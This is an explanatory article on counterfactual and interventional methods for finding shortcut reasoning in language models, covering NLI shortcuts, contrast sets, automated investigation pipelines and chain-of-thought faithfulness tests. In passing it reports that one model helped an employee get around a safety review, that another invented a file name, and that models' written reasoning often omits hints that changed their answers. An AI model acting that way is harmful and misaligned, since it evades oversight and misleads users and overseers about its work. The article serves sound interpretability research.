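# Counterfactual methods for finding faulty reasoning in neural networks

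## What counts as faulty reasoning in a network, and what is a counterfactual test?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule the trained network uses to get from an input to an answer. A high test score does not reveal the rule either, because quite different rules can give the same answers on the test examples. Counterfactual methods are experiments for telling such rules apart. An experimenter changes one thing, in the input or inside the network, runs the network again, and compares the new output with the output each candidate rule would give. Most recent work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots.

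A model's *reasoning pattern* is the rule, or the sequence of internal steps, by which it gets from an input to its answer. This need not involve deliberation or awareness. Even a model that responds to a single word has a reasoning pattern, though a poor one.

### Two rules for spotting a contradiction

Suppose a language model receives two sentences, A and B, and has to decide whether B contradicts A. Rule 1 compares meanings, and gives "contradiction" when A and B cannot both be true. Rule 2 ignores A altogether, and gives "contradiction" whenever B contains a negation such as "not", "no" or "nobody". On plenty of ordinary pairs the two rules agree:

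| Sentence A | Sentence B | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy is swimming in a pool. | Nobody is in the pool. | contradiction | contradiction |
| The shop is open. | The shop is not open. | contradiction | contradiction |
| A woman is reading a newspaper. | A woman is reading. | no contradiction | no contradiction |
| Two dogs are running along a beach. | Some animals are outdoors. | no contradiction | no contradiction |

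A model that follows rule 2 gets all four right. If we replace "open" with "closed" in sentence A of the shop example, the pair becomes "The shop is closed" / "The shop is not open". The two sentences now agree, so rule 1 gives "no contradiction". Rule 2 still gives "contradiction" because B hasn't changed.

The edited pair is a *counterfactual input*, a copy of an input with one chosen factor changed and the rest kept as close as possible to the original. If the model answers "contradiction", it is not following rule 1, at least on this pair. This doesn't prove that it is following rule 2, because other crude rules, such as one that responds only to the word "not", predict the same answer.

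Rule 2 is an example of a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on the usual data by using a cue that is not a valid reason for them. Following this rule improves accuracy on real training data. In natural language inference, the task the example comes from, a model labels sentence pairs as entailment (B follows from A), contradiction or neutral. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate the contradiction label in two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Cues of this general kind were enough to classify more than half of MultiNLI and two thirds of SNLI correctly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" always appeared with the contradiction label. These patterns probably arise because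 people who have to invent a contradicting sentence find it easiest to negate the original. Even the most telling words are fairly rare, though, so a model trained on such data probably learns a mix of cues rather than a single rule like rule 2.

### Wrong answers, shortcuts and false explanations

People use "faulty reasoning" to mean several things, which require different kinds of evidence. The simplest is a wrong answer. Anyone who knows the right answer can spot the error, but the error alone is little help in finding its cause.

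A right answer that comes from a shortcut is harder to catch than a wrong one. Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut as long as the cue it relies on and the valid reason occur together. The network fails later, on inputs where only one of them is present.

A model's explanation can also be wrong about what caused its answer. Suppose a model following rule 2 answers "contradiction" for the open shop and adds: "Sentence A states that the shop is open and sentence B denies it, so they cannot both be true." The answer is right and the argument is valid, but the explanation is false as an account of how the model reached its answer, because sentence A played no part. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it correctly describes what caused the answer, and they apply the same standard to a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering.

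None of these faults implies the others. A model could follow rule 2 and report it accurately ("B contains 'not'"), or follow rule 1 and describe it badly. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model lacks a sound rule, but showing this requires looking at how these networks work inside.

### From tokens to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that reflects how people use the token.

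From there the text passes through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which starts out as the embedding plus information about the token's place in the text. Every layer contains several *attention heads*, which bring in information from the current and earlier positions. In "The shop is not open", a head working at "open" can fetch information from "not". Each layer also contains an *MLP block* (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network in its own right), which transforms the vector at one position without consulting the others. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives a compact account of the arrangement: each component takes the residual stream as input and adds its result back. The vector that leaves the last layer, L, is therefore a plain sum:

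final vector = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

A last step converts this vector into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to be the next token.

An *activation* is any number or vector that the network computes while processing an input. Activations vary with the input, unlike weights, which are fixed after training. Researchers often inspect activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

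A network adds up its components' results, so a sound rule and a shortcut can operate at the same time, and the larger contribution decides the answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this in six open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are far smaller than today's leading systems. They wrote 648 prompts, each in a plain and a negated version. In a typical failure, a model completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

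The models scored the right answer above the wrong one on 92 to 97 per cent of the plain prompts, but on only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated ones, which is close to chance. Yet adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95 per cent of cases, so some part of the networks was processing it. Zhou and colleagues then disabled attention in the later layers by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token of the text. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent.

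Those figures are for the best starting layer in each model, so part of the gain may come from the choice of layer. About a third of the prompts also still fail. The result is still good evidence that late attention was overriding a working mechanism. *Failure by Interference* (2025) similarly attributes errors in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms outweighing sound ones.

### Information that the network never uses

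One way to find out which rule a network follows is to look for traces of the rule in its activations. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Even if a probe predicts almost perfectly whether sentence B contains a negation, this doesn't show that the network follows rule 2. Comparing meanings also requires registering the "not", so the probe should succeed whichever rule the network follows.

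There is a deeper problem, which is that information can sit in an activation without any later computation depending on it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a tiny network to prove the point. It takes three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. In between are three hidden units with the values

u₁ = i + j,  u₂ = i + j + k,  u₃ = k

and the output is 0·u₁ + 1·u₂ + 0·u₃. A probe on u₁ recovers the partial sum i + j perfectly, and a probe on u₃ recovers k. Someone looking at those probes might well decide that the network first adds i and j, then adds k. It does nothing of the sort, since both units have weight zero and u₂ does all the work.

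An *intervention* exposes the mistake. It sets part of the input, the written reasoning or the activations to a chosen value and lets the model run on. Formally, the experimenter replaces the equation that normally determines one variable with a constant and leaves every other equation alone. Given the digits 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. If it added k to the partial sum, setting u₁ to 9 would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6.

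The same gap appears in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues took BERT, an earlier language model, and trained it further on sentence pairs full of quantifiers and negations, on which it reached 88 per cent accuracy. They then looked for where it represented the relation between the two sentences' object phrases. Probes found that information at nearly every location they tried, and correcting for the probes' ability to learn arbitrary labels barely changed the result. When the researchers instead replaced activations with ones from other sentence pairs (a form of activation patching), only a few locations affected the answer in the way the relation should. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, noting that an entry that predicts a property well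 may not be a variable the model uses.

### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a general scheme for this difference between seeing and doing. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts causal questions into three levels, often called the rungs of a ladder, and holds that evidence from a lower rung cannot by itself answer a question on a higher one.

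Questions on the rung of *association* can be answered by observation alone. One example is whether the model answers "contradiction" more often when B contains a negation. On ordinary data it will, whichever of the two rules it follows. Probe results are also evidence of association. Pearl gives the example of a shop's sales records, which cannot be used to predict what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because past price rises took place in other circumstances.

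*Intervention* requires changing something. For example, an experimenter could delete the negation from B across a whole set of pairs and measure how the share of "contradiction" answers changes.

The *counterfactual* rung concerns a single case that has already happened. For example, the model answered "contradiction" to the pair "The shop is closed" / "The shop is not open", and the counterfactual question is whether it would have given that answer without the "not". Researchers cannot answer this type of question with a drug trial, because they cannot rerun the same months for a treated patient without the drug.

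Interpretability researchers usually report an intervention's effect as an average over many inputs, and an average effect reaches the second rung. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place standard activation patching there for this reason. An average can hide changes in individual answers, as the shop example shows. Suppose half the pairs are like "open" / "not open" and half are like "closed" / "not open", and we delete every "not". A model that follows rule 1 changes its answer on every pair. But half the answers go from "contradiction" to "no contradiction" and half go the other way, so the share of "contradiction" answers stays at 50 per cent and the average effect is zero. Under rule 2, the share drops from 100 per cent to zero.

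The average also depends on which inputs and interventions it includes. Asiaee (*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, 2026) treats a reported score as an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. He notes that swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 tests a much weaker claim than swapping each with probability 0.5.

It is less settled whether experiments on networks can reach the third rung. We can run a network twice on the same input, which we can't do with a patient. Asiaee notes that a network has no extra randomness inside it, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always produce the same output. This seems to make single-case counterfactuals easy, but Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim also needs a model of how the variables interact and of what stays fixed between the actual run and the imagined one. Patching alone does not provide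 that model.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the question is worded. "What if this activation had held these particular numbers?" has a definite answer that anyone with access to the network can compute. Answering "What if the model had not registered the negation?" requires knowing which activations carry the negation and what they would otherwise have contained, and more than one account of that may fit the same experiments.

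When a model writes text, it usually draws each next token at random according to the probabilities, so the text may differ after an intervention only because the draws did. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) address this by treating each draw as adding a random number to every logit and picking the token with the largest total. Given a text that the model has already produced, their method samples noise values consistent with that text and reuses them after the intervention. Their choice of noise is a reasonable convention, but no experiment on the model could confirm it, because other descriptions of the draw give identical probabilities under every intervention but imply different counterfactuals.

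Most researchers in the field use "counterfactual" more loosely than Pearl does. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses it for any activation that a component would not take on the given input without intervention. Mueller traces the idea to David Hume and David Lewis. Lewis held that an event E depends causally on C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Under this looser usage, a method called counterfactual can produce evidence that is only interventional, the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder.

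This looseness also affects how researchers word their findings. Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the evidence supported. They assigned verbs such as "encodes" to rungs of the ladder, but some researchers may have intended weaker claims than those rungs imply.

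## What does changing the input reveal?

The shop sentences were a small input test, with one pair, one changed word and one answer. A firm conclusion requires more than this, because a language model's answers vary from run to run and almost any edit changes more than the experimenter intended.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. One function in the script, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds the result down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually wrote that the function returns 2 to 9.

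Gemma may be making the error because it treats the names "max" and "min" as limits without following the arithmetic through, or because the rest of the script interferes. If the names are to blame, renaming the parameters should remove the error, and deleting the rest of the script should not. If the surrounding code is to blame, the results should be reversed. The experimenter needs both edits, because without one that should leave the error in place, they can't rule out that any change to the prompt would remove it.

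A single response to each version could also mislead, because the model draws its words at random. Karvonen and colleagues therefore drew 30 responses to each version and counted how many gave the wrong range. With the original names 26 of the 30 were wrong, and with the names "a" and "b" only 1 was. Further edits narrowed the cause down:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
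|---|---|
| original names, "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "a" and "min" | 17% |
| "max" and "offset" | 7% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| original names, rest of the script deleted | 93% |
| original names, with a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |
| original names, with a request to find bugs | 43% |

Changing either name removes most of the error, so Gemma mainly goes wrong when both names suggest a limit. The surrounding script does not contribute to the error. With 30 responses, a measured rate is typically off by about 9 points when the true rate is 50 per cent, and the difference between two such rates by about 13. The fall from 87 to 3 per cent is far too large to be due to chance, but the fall to 73 per cent could be.

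The result of asking Gemma to find bugs is harder to classify. The request halved the error rate, but 43 per cent of the responses were still wrong. The AI agent that ran these experiments counted the remaining errors as evidence against the idea that Gemma was keeping quiet about a bug to seem helpful. Reluctance to mention a bug can't be the whole cause, but the wording of the task evidently matters as well as the names.

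### HANS: sentences on which the rules disagree

Researchers were already using this logic on earlier networks. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built the HANS test set to check for three shortcuts they suspected in models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. The broadest, lexical overlap, is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of sentence B appears in sentence A. This gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" / "The actor paid the judge". If we swap the two people in A, every word of B still appears there, but B no longer follows.

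The other shortcuts are narrower versions of the same idea. A model using the subsequence shortcut assumes that A implies any unbroken stretch of its words, so it infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". A model using the constituent shortcut assumes that A implies any complete grammatical unit within it, so it infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

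The MNLI training data gave good reason to suspect such rules, since 2,158 pairs support the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in A and none in B, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut.

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model couldn't succeed by rejecting absurd sentences.

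BERT scored 84 per cent on ordinary MNLI pairs. On HANS it scored 95 per cent or more where the shortcuts give the right answer. Where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16 per cent for lexical overlap, 4 per cent for subsequences and 16 per cent for constituents. If its answers to these sentences were merely random, it should have scored about 50 per cent, so scores this far below that are good evidence of a systematic wrong rule.

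Some HANS sentences are unnatural, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", which is grammatical but which few people would write. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76 per cent against 92. But they did about equally well when the answer was "entailment" (75 per cent) and when it wasn't (77 per cent), so odd phrasing alone doesn't explain why BERT failed almost entirely on one of the two answers.

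The shortcuts only roughly describe what BERT does. It got none of the pairs right when the subject and object change places, but 39 per cent right when A joins two people with "and". A model that always applied lexical overlap would have failed equally on both. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same version of BERT had done well on other tasks that require telling subjects from objects. BERT probably had the grammatical information but didn't use it for inference after training on MNLI.

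### Contrast sets: small edits that change the right answer

A test like HANS can only find the shortcuts its designers had in mind. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead asked experts on each dataset to edit existing test examples slightly, in ways that would usually change the right answer. The idea goes back to minimal pairs in linguistics, words such as "pat" and "bat" that differ in a single sound, which shows that the sound matters to meaning in that language.

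Formally, a contrast set around an input x is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where x′ is a nearby input, y′ is its right answer, d is a measure of distance and ε is a small limit. Nobody has a satisfactory d for text, so in practice the experts judge what counts as a small change. They work without looking at any model's answers, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's quirks.

A model is *consistent* on a contrast set if it gets every version right, including the original. Consistency is a much stricter measure than accuracy. Suppose a task has two possible answers and each example has one edited copy with the opposite answer. A model that ignores whatever the expert changed will give the same answer to both, so its accuracy will be 50 per cent and its consistency zero.

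Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 94 to 84 per cent. On DROP, a set of questions that require arithmetic or sorting over a paragraph, the model's score fell from 80 to 54, and it was consistent on only 39 per cent of the sets. On four datasets, researchers who hadn't written the edits also took the test. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so the edited examples weren't inherently much harder.

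The most telling result came from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser got both sentences right in 17 per cent of such pairs. It seems to have picked an attachment from the words "demanded talks with" and largely ignored what came next. The same type of parser scores 95.7 per cent on a standard benchmark, where this weakness has little effect on the score.

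Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets can only provide evidence against a model. One wrong answer proves that the model departs from the right rule near that example, but a perfect score proves much less, because no one can write out every nearby input. HANS has the same limitation.

All these scores come from models of 2020 or earlier, so they can't be used to judge current ones. Fixed test sets also become less useful as models improve. Karvonen and colleagues searched MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, for questions that Qwen3.5-397B reliably gets wrong. They found few, and in many of those the answer key seemed to be wrong.

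### The smallest change that flips a decision

The tests so far choose an edit and then look at the output. We can also choose the output we want and search for the smallest edit that produces it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a bank denies a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

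A counterfactual explanation identifies the variable values that led the system to return score p, and the other values that would have led it to return p′ if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues call the result the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy, but they note that several different explanations are often more useful than the closest one. An applicant, for example, may be unable to change the variable that needs the smallest adjustment.

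A counterfactual explanation helps someone who wants to contest a decision or get a different one next time. It can also expose a fault, for instance if the smallest change that secures the loan is a different postcode. But it describes how the decision depends on the applicant's circumstances and does not reveal the system's internal logic. The bank's program might apply a cut-off to income, or compare income with debt, and it would be correct either way to say that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

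Holding everything else constant can also produce unrealistic applicants, such as a trainee with a director's salary. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing income and career together in such cases. That makes the imagined applicant more realistic, but we can no longer tell which of the two changes affected the result. The same trade-off applies to input tests on text.

### UNMASK: automating the suspicion

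HANS and contrast sets depend on people suspecting the right patterns. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give much of that work to a language model, GPT-4o. Their program shows it batches of training examples without the labels and asks for recurring surface patterns. GPT-4o has to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, for example by checking whether sentence B contains "never", "no" or "not".

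On MNLI this produced 625 candidates. The program removed duplicates and faulty code, then kept patterns that predicted a label both in one part of the data and in another part held back for checking. It ranked the remaining patterns and took the top ten, which included three versions of word overlap and the negation cue behind rule 2, although nobody had set the program to look for either.

A pattern can predict the label in the data without the model relying on it, so the next stage uses edits. Experts who write contrast sets keep the misleading cue and change the right answer. UNMASK does the reverse. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the pattern disappears and the right answer stays the same. Code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the answer still holds. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. The program then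 measures how much the classifier's probability for the suspect label y has moved:

Δp = p(y | edited input) − p(y | original input)

When the input is changed but the right answer stays the same, the probability given by a classifier that relies on meaning should hardly change. Ravuru and Srivastava count a shortcut as confirmed when the probability falls by a statistically significant amount that averages more than 3 percentage points.

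Tests confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, a similar network with better training. Removing negation from sentence B lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, depending on the version of the pattern.

The edits are the weak point here. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs and found that 5 no longer clearly had the same answer, typically because GPT-4o had softened a word such as "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a perfect classifier that uses no shortcut could drop by as much as 100 points on those edits and not at all on the rest. Its average drop would then be up to 10 points, which is more than the measured effect of negation.

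The edits probably didn't change the right answer. BERT also predicted "contradiction" too often on unedited pairs that contained the negation but had a different right answer. For one pattern, in which A contains a word such as "there" or "is" and B contains "no" or "none", the edits shifted BERT's results by about 7 points but barely changed RoBERTa's on the same sentences. If the edits had changed the right answer, RoBERTa's results should have shifted too.

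One pattern, "always" or "every" in A together with "never" or "no" in B, failed the test on both models. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest correlation with its label, and Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as a sign that a model need not come to rely on a strong correlation in the data. But the test had only 27 edited pairs for this pattern, and the average fall was 7.4 points, about the same as for negation in general, which had 421 pairs. With so few pairs, the test can't show that the models ignore the pattern.

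Edits also tend to change several things at once. Removing the word overlap from a pair of sentences takes heavy rewriting, and the effects of any other changes are counted as part of the effect of overlap. When an example contains several of the suspect patterns, the program removes them together by default, so Δp is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. On a dataset of toxic online comments, all ten patterns passed this joint test on BERT, but interjections failed when the program removed them alone.

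Film reviews offer a useful check on the method. Words like "terrible" predict a negative review very well, and the program picked them out. It confirmed none of the 13 such patterns it could test in two datasets. Replacing "terrible" with another harsh word leaves a review just as negative, and BERT treated it that way.

UNMASK can only find shortcuts that a line of code can describe using surface features of the text, so it will miss a classifier's reliance on topic or writing style.

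### CHIVE: investigating behaviour in real conversations

A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, and many of its odd habits don't appear in any test set. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, the pipeline behind the randomNum case, to find and explain such habits automatically. It has four stages:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 times each.
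2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour, such as whether a response treats "max" as the top of the range. The question then stays fixed, which makes the rates from different experiments comparable.
3. **Investigate.** An agent proposes causes and runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and draws 30 new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for every response.
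4. **Verify.** A judge reads the whole record and scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Only investigations that average at least 8 out of 10 go into the evaluation data.

An investigation costs one or two dollars. Some of the causes CHIVE found would be hard to guess. One model helped an employee get around a safety review because it was instructed to be "direct, honest, and bold". Another invented a file name because it was instructed to write "NO other text". Without that instruction, it always pointed out that the file was missing.

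The results also give some idea of how input tests fare on models from 2025 and 2026. From the same 4,714 prompts, CHIVE produced 1,408 investigations of Gemma-3-27B and 1,268 of the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. So a model that makes few consistent errors on exam questions still does many unexpected things in ordinary use. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that more capable models produced fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. Such cases may be rarer still in today's leading systems, which are more capable than the models they investigated.

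Karvonen and colleagues rely on the individual experiments rather than the agent's explanation, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. They turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard claims in between.

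The wide gap keeps sampling noise from determining the label, but it also excludes causes of moderate strength. The request to find bugs changed Gemma's error rate by 44 points, so it would be labelled neither true nor false. A behaviour that occurs 30 per cent of the time can't fall by 50 points, even if an edit eliminates it.

Some behaviour is too unstable to explain this way. A slight rewording of a prompt may change the name of a story's main character from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. An experimenter who tried only one edit could easily conclude that the reworded phrase caused the change. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had an agent redo each edit from a description, and kept only the claims that held up. They also removed edits that changed several factors. Each of these filters kept about 90 per cent of the claims.

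CHIVE lost far more claims by requiring a concrete mechanism and balancing true and false claims. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after all the filtering. CHIVE's main results therefore concern behaviour with a fairly clean cause, and nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour has such a cause.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help us predict what the model will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measure this as *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to edited inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, we should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has helped us predict the model's answer even though it is false about birds.

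To score an explanation, a language model writes related questions, and people decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each. The main score is

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

A second score, *generality*, measures how varied those questions are. Without it, an explanation could do well by covering only near-copies of the original question.

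In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in a Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't hard to find. Across a set of yes/no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise.

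An observer's wrong prediction doesn't always mean that the model's explanation was false. Suppose a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model then answers that pigs can't. It may be following the stated rule but failing to classify pigs as omnivores. A correct prediction is also ambiguous, because the observer might have made it without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore compares predictions made before and after the observer sees the explanation, and counts only the improvement. Its observers are people and language models.

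### Do activations help with the prediction?

Karvonen and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to judge three tools for reading activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked it to predict how likely one of CHIVE's claims was to be true. In some runs, Claude could also consult one of the tools up to five times. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, with a short description of each dictionary entry; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

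None of the tools helped the predictor. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemma, the score was 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did markedly worse with two of them.

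The tools' output usually mentioned both the factor in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the link for only 3 of 479 true claims. The output was sometimes misleading. In one case, Gemma copied "xqc" from a default setting in the prompt and used it as the name of a channel on the streaming site Twitch. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

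Similar tools did well in earlier exercises where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. A hidden word stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The causes CHIVE finds are already in the prompt, along with many things that had no effect, so an observer needs to know which of them mattered.

The comparison excluded activation patching and every other method that intervenes. Each claim's label comes from editing the prompt, so a predictor that could edit the prompt would just run the experiment, and one that could change activations might approximate it. The negative result therefore applies only to reading activations, and whether intervening on them works remains untested here. Anyone who can run the model can check these claims by trying the edit, so nobody needs a tool for them. Karvonen and colleagues use them as a stand-in for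 questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test.

### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether an edit would have changed its behaviour, and trained it to give the verified yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B this way, as well as Qwen3.5-397B, which also acted as its own investigator.

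Both models got better at predicting the results of new investigations, including ones based on a different source of prompts. On these new investigations, they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 given the same transcripts. They also improved on tests with cues planted in the prompt, which the training hadn't covered.

The improvement in ranking claims didn't always lead to useful answers. In one test, users described a quarrel and added their own view of who was in the wrong. When that view had changed the model's verdict, the trained Qwen3.5-397B reported the influence only 11 per cent of the time, though it never reported one that wasn't there. Qwen3-8B reported an influence in every case before training. Afterwards, it reported 82 per cent of the real influences, with 9 per cent false alarms.

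When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B that Qwen was trained on, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The same held with the roles reversed, so the models probably didn't learn to introspect. Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific edits and were often wrong.

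### Causes nobody tests and computations nobody sees

An investigator can only test the causes it thinks of. Karvonen and colleagues expect this to be a minor problem, because a leading model should usually hit on roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 guesses. As evidence, they took four published cases in which researchers had traced a behaviour to its cause, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. The known cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. But researchers had already explained all four cases, so the sample couldn't have included a cause that nobody would think of.

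Even testing every possible input would not establish how a network computes its answers. One network could add three digits as (i + j) + k and another as i + (j + k). Both give the same answer to every input, so changing the digits cannot distinguish them, but damaging the partial sum i + j would affect only the first network.

The randomNum error also has two possible explanations. Gemma may never work out the true range when the parameter names suggest a different one. Or it may work out the range correctly and the names then override the result, much as late attention overrode a working mechanism for negation in the models Zhou and colleagues studied. According to the agent's report, Gemma traces each step of the arithmetic correctly before it states the wrong range, which fits the second explanation slightly better. But the steps it writes down may have little to do with how it arrives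 at the range. Renaming the parameters wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it would remove the error in either case.

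## Does the model use the reasoning it writes down?

In the randomNum case, readers could see that the steps Gemma wrote did not lead to its answer. In most chains of thought, the steps do lead to the answer, but they might read the same if the model had reached that answer before writing them. This matters in practice because developers have people and other models read chains of thought for signs of bad reasoning.

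A chain of thought can be unfaithful because it leaves out something that influenced the answer, or because it contains steps that had no influence. Researchers look for omissions by adding a cue to the prompt, and for steps that had no influence by editing the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

### Planting a cue in the prompt

Suppose a model reliably answers B to a multiple-choice question. We add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" to the prompt, and the model switches to C. Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so the added line caused the switch. We then read the chain of thought that came with the new answer. If it argues for C on the merits and never mentions the professor, it omits the factor that decided the answer. The usual score is

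acknowledgement rate = switches to the cued answer where the chain mentions the cue / all switches to the cued answer

Cases where the model ignores the cue don't count, because the chain then has no influence to report.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion changed models' answers without appearing in the explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that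 mentioned it.

Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint and found that they mentioned the hints at rates from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). So the low figures from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general. The rate varied with the kind of hint too, and was 53.9 per cent when the hint was a suggestion from the user. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints in a set of logic puzzles but under 2 per cent of the helpful ones.

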